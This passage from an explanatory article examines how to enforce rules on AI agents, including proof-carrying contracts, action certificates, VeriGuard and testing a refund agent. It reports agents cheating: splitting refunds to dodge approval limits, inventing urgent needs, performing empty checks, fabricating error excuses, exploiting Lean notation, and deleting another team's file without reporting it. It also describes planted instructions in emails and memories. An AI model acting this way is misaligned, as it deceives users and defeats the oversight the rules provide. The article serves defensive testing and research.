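If the agent supplied the statement to be proved, it could choose an easier one. Letting it control even the notation is risky. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which agents submitting proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, exploited changes to the notation to get trivial proofs accepted.

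The situation may also change while the agent looks for a proof. Between calls, the Airlock runs a control routine that can wait, correct a problem or close the contract. Each proof must allow for a stated number of these control steps, and the request lapses if more than that have run.

### The travel contract

In the main example from Ciliberto and colleagues, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The family can't inspect the agent. The contract limits spending to 2,000 euros, allows only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and lets the passport go only to the consulate. The Airlock holds the agency's fee of 300 euros in escrow. The parties appoint an *expert* to rate hotels from photos and reviews, in this case a particular model with a fixed prompt.

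| The agent's request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission | Refused | The hotel has no rating |
| Rate Belvedere, then rate it again | 5 both times | The Airlock reuses the recorded rating |
| Rate Hotel Aurora, then book a night for 900 euros | Rated 8 and booked | The booking satisfies every clause |
| Send the passport to an address given in an email | Refused | The address isn't the consulate's |
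| Claim the fee | Refused | The visa is still pending |
| Claim the fee after the consulate grants the visa | 300 euros paid | The trip is booked and the visa granted |

The Airlock blocks the calls prompted by the commission and by the planted instruction in the email because their proof obligations are false, so no correct proof exists. It does this without detecting either one. When the work is done, the family can't withhold the fee, since the agent needs only a proof that the goal holds.

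Requiring a proof can also be less restrictive than a fixed rule. A limit of 600 euros a night would keep the trip within budget, but it would refuse the 900-euro night even if the next two cost 500 each, for a total of only 1,900.

### A refund budget of 1,000 euros

Suppose the shop limits the agent's total refunds to 1,000 euros. The agent has already refunded 780 euros and now proposes a refund of 180 euros, then one of 50 euros.

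Ciliberto and colleagues describe a payment ledger that suits this case. The Airlock records each payment in the ledger before asking the payment service to make it. If `r` is the recorded total and `q` the proposed refund, the total during the call is either `r` or `r + q`. The clause is `r ≤ 1000`.

- **180 euros:** the total can be 780 or 960. Both are within the limit, so the agent can prove the obligation with simple arithmetic, and the refund goes ahead.
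- **50 euros:** the total can be 960 or 1,010. The second figure breaks the clause, so no proof exists. The agent could still refund up to 40 euros.

The proof depends on what the agent's view includes. If the view left out the total, the agent could establish only that it was at most 1,000. A proof for the first refund would then have to hold even if the total were already 900. The refund would raise that total to 1,080, so the Airlock would reject a refund that was safe.

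The ledger counts refunds that are still in progress and those that later fail, just as a Dogwood policy that adds up requests does. A retry reuses the original entry, so the ledger doesn't count it twice.

A policy engine with access to the ledger could check `r + q ≤ 1000` directly, so the proof adds little here. Proofs are more useful when a bad outcome is easy to define but the actions that lead to it are hard to list. Ciliberto and colleagues compare this to driving, where people know what a crash is but can't easily list every situation in which braking would cause one.

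The shop could also give `refund` a precondition that reads any limits the agent has stated. A precondition only adds to what the agent must prove, so this preserves narrowing.

### Two guarantees and seven assumptions

The first guarantee, *commitment*, is that the clauses hold from the start of the contract until it closes, even in the middle of a call and whatever the agent submits. The second, *completion*, is that a contract in the standard form ends in at most one of three ways: it never starts, it pays out after a proof that the goal holds, or the control routine terminates it for an agreed reason such as a deadline.

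Neither guarantee means that the agent will finish its work. For R3, the shop could have the control routine reject the case or pass it to a person as the deadline approaches.

| Assumption | Meaning | How it could fail in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker accepts only true statements | A bug lets a false proof through |
| Coverage | The models include every state that can arise | `refund` records a fee that its model omits |
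| Initialization and control | The control routine starts the contract only if the clauses hold, and keeps them true between calls | The contract starts with 1,200 euros already refunded |
| Execution integrity | The Airlock works as specified and runs exactly the call that the agent proved safe | Somebody changes 180 to 1,800 after the check |
| Fidelity | The records stay true of the world | The payment service sends more than the ledger shows |
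| Adequacy | Keeping the clauses gives the parties the protection they want | The budget leaves out store credit |
| Isolation | The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent has the payment password |

The first four assumptions are enough to guarantee commitment in the Airlock's records. Completion also requires that only the settlement and control routines can close the contract, and that settlement needs a proof of the goal. Fidelity and adequacy extend both guarantees from the records to the world, and isolation makes them hold for every agent, including a malicious one.

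The assumption about control replaces a shield's look-ahead. Because the control routine can keep the clauses true from any state that satisfies them, a proof doesn't have to cover later calls. The contract's author must make such a routine possible, for example by reserving enough time and money to close the contract safely.

Ciliberto and colleagues have published the definitions in Lean, with machine-checked proofs of results from the paper. These proofs take the assumptions as premises, so they can't show that a particular payment service respects its limits.

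The team has not measured any agent on real tasks. The travel session is an illustration with simplified proofs, and it is unclear how often an agent would find a proof in time. Arithmetic like the refund budget should be easy to prove, and an agent can pass harder problems to a separate AI prover. But no general procedure can settle every proof obligation that the logic can express, and a call without a proof doesn't run, even if it is safe.

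### Action certificates

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) describes a simpler check. A *trust boundary* separates the language model, which only proposes actions, from a small program that decides whether they run. For each tool, a person writes a precondition and a postcondition that the program can evaluate. The program checks the precondition, runs the action, checks the postcondition and issues an *action certificate* in Lean. The certificates for a run form a chain, in which each action starts from the state the previous one left.

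The agent doesn't have to find a proof, because the program can decide the conditions itself. But the program checks the postcondition only after the action, so that check can detect a wrong refund but not prevent it. A proof in PC2 covers every modelled outcome before the call runs.

Koomullil tested the gate in a file sandbox with GPT-5 as the agent. In a preliminary check, GPT-5 refused to follow nearly all planted instructions, so Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe actions directly into the runs. The gate blocked 12 of them (67%), short of the 95% target, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked 5 (28%). Neither method blocked any of the six legitimate but destructive actions.

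The program had enforced its rules correctly, and all six misses were actions the rules permitted. Five were deletions within a limit of five. The sixth moved a recently changed file, and the rule for moving files had no condition on age.

### Verifying the policy once

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) completes its proof before the agent starts work. A language model turns an English request into a Python function that allows or denies actions, along with conditions that the function must meet. The system asks the user about ambiguities, tests the function, and uses the verifier Nagini to prove that the function meets the conditions. The function then checks each action during the run.

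On Agent Security Bench, which includes planted instructions and poisoned memories, VeriGuard stopped every attack with each of four models. A language model that simply judged each action also stopped every attack, but agents completed more tasks under VeriGuard. With Claude Sonnet 4, they finished 85.1% of tasks under VeriGuard, compared with 68.3% under the judge.

It is unclear how much the proof contributed to security. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, successful attacks fell to zero before they added formal verification. Task completion depended heavily on how the system responded to a violation. The completion rate was 44.6% when it only blocked the offending tool call, and 63.3% when it also explained the violation and asked for a new plan. When it explained the violation without blocking the call, 11.9% of attacks succeeded.

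In VeriGuard, the agent's own words can also affect the check. The verified function needs structured arguments, which a language model extracts from text that includes the agent's output. Suppose the refund agent writes "the refund is under 200 euros" beside a call to refund 350 euros. If the extracting model takes the amount from that sentence, the function correctly applies R2 to the wrong number and allows the refund. In PC2, by contrast, the proof is about the exact arguments of the call.

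### Honesty, missing clauses and appointed judges

With PC2, the clauses hold whether or not the agent is honest, provided the assumptions are true. A separate prover can write the proof, which doesn't have to record why the agent chose a call, so an unfaithful explanation can't weaken the guarantee. But this also means a proof can't replace a stated reason when somebody wants to know the agent's motive. The travel agent could pass over a hotel rated 9 and book one rated 7 that pays a commission, and the Airlock would accept the proof.

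A proof also can't make up for a missing clause. The formulas in the travel contract require a hotel for each night, but the hotels don't have to be in the same city. An agent could book three good hotels in three countries and still collect the fee. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using AI to draft clauses and search for such cases before the parties sign, much as a solver can search for refunds that expose a mistake in R2.

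"Suitable hotel" is difficult in another way, because no formula defines it. The contract counts a hotel as suitable if the appointed model recorded a rating of at least 7 for it. Fixing the model and reusing its first answer prevents the agent from asking repeatedly until it gets a high enough rating, but a hotel can still write its description to raise its rating.

The shop could handle the broken parcel in the same way, by using a model to judge the customer's photo and requiring the agent to prove that the recorded verdict is "broken". This is better than relying on the agent's word, as long as the agent can't choose or edit the photo. If the customer sends a convincing fake, the proof will still be correct and the shop will pay.

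## Testing whether the agent obeys the rule and defeats its purpose

A correctly enforced rule can fail when customers submit fake photos. It can also fail when the agent obeys every rule but defeats this one's purpose, even unintentionally. The trace then contains no violation, so the shop has to look for other signs.

| What the agent does | Example in the shop | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Invents a fact to meet a condition | Calls a claim urgent to get an exception | The fact first appears after a refusal, and neither the customer nor any tool supplied it |
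| Splits one action into several below a limit | Pays 350 euros as 180 plus 170 | Several refunds on one order, each just under 200 euros |
| Gets the same effect from an action no rule names | Sends a 350-euro voucher | Refunds fall, but the total value given to customers doesn't |
| Performs a required check emptily | Looks up the customer's earlier claims and ignores them | The agent's next call is the same whatever the check returns |
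| States a limit too weak to bind | Promises to refund at most 10,000 euros | The limit blocks nothing, even when a tester plants a mistake |
| Reports success after a refusal | Writes "your refund is on its way" | The message doesn't match the trace |

### Invented facts and empty checks

In the travel bookings that Anand and colleagues studied, unshielded agents often invented an urgent business need after reading in the booking tool's rejection message that business class required one. Progent didn't catch this because its rules checked only that the travel class was a valid option. DynaGuard's language model judge blocked the invented need in 10 runs and allowed it in 2. When MENTOR refused a booking, it suggested economy instead, which gave the agent no reason to claim urgency. The agent still invented a need in only one run, and MENTOR blocked that booking too.

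A refusal that names the missing fact can prompt an agent to supply it. This does no harm if the program reads the fact from a source the agent can't write to, such as the order record.

Empty checks are harder to spot because the required call is in the trace. Like Qwen3, unshielded Llama 3.1 contradicted its own lookups in SOP-Bench's patient-registration tasks, and it did so in 48% of its "successful" runs. The benchmark missed this partly because its simulated registration tool ignored its inputs and returned the stored correct answer. MENTOR had a rule that the inputs must match the lookups, and no successful run with its written advice contradicted its lookups.

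That repair works when the result of the check feeds directly into a later call, but not for a customer's claim history, which the agent is supposed to weigh rather than copy.

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a good outcome that hides a broken procedure. It scores agents separately on the result, the resources they used, their service to the user, and their procedure, meaning whether their actions followed policy and their statements matched the data they saw. In tests of GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral, the procedure score was independent of the other three, so a high completion rate is poor evidence that an agent carried out its checks properly.

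### The split refund

Suppose a customer claims 350 euros for a broken item and no manager has replied. R2 requires approval when `large_refund(o)` is true, which happens only if a single attempt reaches 200 euros. The agent pays 180 euros and then 170. Neither payment reaches 200 euros, so R2 as written allows both.

Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, illustrate the same problem with an agent that buys office supplies. It may spend up to 100 dollars per purchase without approval and up to 250 dollars a day. Three 90-dollar purchases each stay within the first limit but together exceed the second. Checking each purchase more accurately wouldn't help, because no single purchase shows the violation. The agent may have had an innocent reason for buying three times. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents, warns of the same weakness in rules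 that apply to one transaction at a time.

The repair is a running total for each order. Let `paid(o)` be the sum of all earlier refunds on order `o`, including any still in progress but not those that definitely failed, and let `a` be the new amount:

`G ((refund(o, a) ∧ paid(o) + a ≥ 200) → approved(o, paid(o) + a))`

| Refunds on one order, with no approval | R2 as written | R2 with a running total |
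|---|---|---|
| 180, then 170 | Allows both | Blocks the second |
| 150, then 40 | Allows both | Allows both |
| 120 for a lamp, then 90 for a vase | Allows both | Blocks the second |

The approval has to cover the new total, 350 euros in the first row. Otherwise the manager might see a request for 170 euros and not know about the 180 the shop has already paid.

The third row shows a case that the repair newly blocks, in which two cheap items broke and the agent handled each one sensibly. The block is correct if R2 is meant to limit what the shop can lose on one order, but a mistake if R2 is meant to make a manager look at expensive items. The original sentence, "a refund of 200 euros or more needs a manager's approval", doesn't settle this, so the shop has to decide which purpose it intends.

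The repair also takes effect only at the second payment. If the manager then rejects the claim, the shop has already lost 180 euros. Requiring approval whenever the claimed item cost 200 euros or more would prevent that, but the manager would then also have to review a 20-euro refund for a scratch on such an item.

The total's place in the policy also matters. In *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, a policy rejects a request if adding the new amount would exceed that policy's limit. But the engine approves a request if any of the agent's policies permits it, so a second policy can allow a payment that the first would reject. In Cedar, the shop should put the total in a `forbid` policy, which no `permit` can override.

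A related failure happens when the amount changes after the check. In an insurance example from Kurady and colleagues, a program compares a customer's past losses of 210,000 dollars with a limit of 250,000 and approves an automatic quote. A later document raises the losses by 75,000 dollars to 285,000, but nothing repeats the check. In the shop, this could happen if the program checks a refund of 190 euros and the payment service then adds 15 euros for postage. The check should use the final amount, calculated from the original records just before payment.

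### Actions that no rule names

Forbidding one way of cheating can push an agent towards another. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. A strict prompt that listed forbidden behaviours cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the test's infrastructure, and four models cheated more under the stricter prompts.

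These rules were only in the prompt. A program enforcing them would have blocked the routes it covered but left others open. In *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show*, Dang told five models to cheat and found that one fixed policy on tool calls cut successful cheats by roughly 79%, leaving about a fifth. Dang works for a security vendor, and the experiment doesn't show how often the models would have cheated without being told to.

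`refund` is the only one of the refund agent's six tools that pays anyone. If the shop later adds a tool for vouchers or replacements, R2 won't cover it. A predicate such as `compensated(o, a)`, true of any call that gives the customer something worth `a`, would be safer than one tied to a tool's name. Someone would still have to add each new tool to its definition.

### Limits that don't limit anything

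Few systems compile what an agent writes about itself, so direct evidence on weak limits is scarce. The closest evidence comes from MetaAct, where most rejected rules had blocked nothing in the failed runs they were meant to prevent.

A program can measure a limit's strength by comparing the calls the shop's rules permit, `P`, with those that remain after narrowing, `P ∩ N`. If the two sets are equal, the limit has no effect. For example, if the shop already caps refunds at the purchase price, a 10,000-euro ceiling on a 150-euro order removes no calls. The limit "only order 81" removes every refund on other orders.

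A vacuous limit does no harm by itself, since the shop's own rules still apply. It becomes dangerous if the shop relaxes its own rules because agents always state a limit.

### False reports after a refusal

When R2 blocks a refund, the agent still has to tell the customer something. In *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) studied what happens when no honest answer fits the agent's instructions. They began with an incident involving a GPT-4o banking agent that had correctly refused to give out billing data before an identity check. When the user threatened that the connection would "die", the agent produced three fake error messages, then carried on normally once the user offered the code it needed. They call it *constraint-evasive fabrication* when an agent invents an outside obstacle and presents it as fact.

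In their experiments, GPT-4o played bank staff and a second model played an increasingly frustrated customer, while a program blocked the step needed to fulfill the customer's request. The researchers then removed honest ways for the agent to get out of the situation, for example by forbidding it to drop its role or blame company policy.

With these exits open, the agent fabricated nothing in 360 turns, but it revealed data from its prompt 62 times, which was honest but not safe. Eight more sessions of 60 turns each were run with several or all of the exits closed, and the agent fabricated in six of them. Fabrications appeared in 14 of 240 turns at the milder of two pressure levels and in 71 of 240 at the stricter one. One agent blamed a slow "hand-off" between the customer records and a billing module, although its prompt described only a loading screen.

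The agent used the real balance when the researchers supplied it before any fabrication, but ignored it in all four trials where it came after two or more fabricated turns. Each combination of timing and pressure had only one trial.

The study tested only one older model and used prompts that put it under strong pressure. Each pressure level added to the previous ones, and the earlier levels already permitted "plausible explanations" and hinted at inventing obstacles, so Rodríguez and colleagues' description of the fabrications as spontaneous seems too strong. The results still show that a program can enforce every rule correctly while the agent lies about why it can't help. MENTOR has the same gap, as Anand and colleagues acknowledge, because it controls only tool calls and can't ensure that the agent's text is true.

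These were false excuses, not false claims of success, but other evidence suggests that agents misreport their actions more widely. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and used some form of deception. The list includes only known incidents, so it doesn't show how often agents do this.

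The shop can reduce the pressure by always giving the agent an honest alternative. One of the five bank roles, a compliance officer, didn't fabricate at the milder level, apparently because it could say, in keeping with its formal manner, that it wasn't authorised to comment. The refund agent could have a standard sentence, "I can't approve this refund myself, so I've passed it to a manager", and a tool that actually passes the case on.

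The shop can also turn the most important statements into tool calls. If customers receive confirmations only through `notify`, with a field for the outcome, a gate can enforce:

`G (notify_refunded(o) → O refunded(o))`

The agent can then send a confirmation only after the payment has gone through. Anything it writes in an ordinary chat message remains unchecked.

### How often agents cheat, and how cheating spreads

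A shop should expect much more of this from some models than from others. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures *reward hacking*, which is meeting a task's scoring criteria without doing the task properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

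| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

(The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).)

How often a model cheats can also depend on what it sees other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail, and its instructions forbade using tricks to pass that test. In one experiment, teams shared a record of earlier submissions. 4% of agents cheated when the record contained only honest work, compared with 94% when it contained a cheat marked "accepted".

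Even though an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated too. Unlike the other models, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Even describing the check to agents could encourage cheating. Of 68 agents that worked alone and were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated. Of 68 agents that had an empty team record and were not told this, 4 cheated. This is consistent with the travel bookings, where agents could read in the rejection message what would get a booking accepted.

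About 80% of Vaid's agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Neither Vaid nor Gray Swan tested compiled constraints, so their figures measure how inclined agents are to cheat, not how often they would get around an enforced rule. Still, if refund agents read one another's case notes, they could copy a split refund marked "paid", and a shop that tests each agent alone would miss this.

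### A test procedure

The shop can look for all six failures with one set of simulated cases.

1. **Measure the outcome in different terms from the rule.** A scorer that counts `large_refund` events can't detect a split refund. The shop could instead add up what each customer received, using bank and voucher records. It can also design cases in which any shortcut leaves a mark. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, build detectable shortcuts into computing tasks, so that a program can identify cheating without relying on a human or a language model to judge it.
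2. **Run the same cases with and without the constraint.** The difference shows what the rule prevents, and also whether something else increases, such as vouchers or refunds of 190 euros.
3. **Vary the facts behind each claimed reason.** The tester gives the agent two complaints that differ only in whether the photo shows a broken parcel. If the agent writes "broken" in 95% of the first kind and 60% of the second, its word is worth little. Changing what a lookup returns exposes empty checks in the same way.
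4. **Count wrongful refusals.** The set needs plenty of cases that the shop wants the agent to settle without help.

Suppose the set contains 100 claims for a single item worth 350 euros, and 100 orders in which two cheaper items broke, worth 210 euros together. The shop has decided that only the first kind needs a manager. With invented results, the comparison might look like this:

| Result | No R2 | R2 as written | R2 with a running total |
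|---|---|---|---|
| 350-euro claims paid in one refund without approval | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| 350-euro claims paid in full without approval | 70 | 25 | 0 |
| Two-item orders that the rule held up | 0 | 20 | 100 |

The original rule looks perfect in the first row, which uses R2's own terms. The second row shows 25 split refunds. The third shows that the repair stops every two-item order, while the original stopped only the 20 in which the agent paid for both items at once. A running total for each item would suit this shop better, with every refund capped at the item's price so that the agent can't assign part of the 350 euros to a cheap vase.

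Somebody should also read a sample of the runs, because a reader may notice a way of defeating the rule's purpose that no measure covers. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, advises evaluators to search actively for cheating.

Test conversations need to be long enough for failures to appear. In the bank experiments, the first fabrication came between turns 11 and 32, so a ten-turn test would have found none. Tests also need enough runs. If an agent cheats in 0.8% of runs, 100 independent runs have about a 45% chance of containing no cheating. The shop would need about 370 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing cheating at least once.
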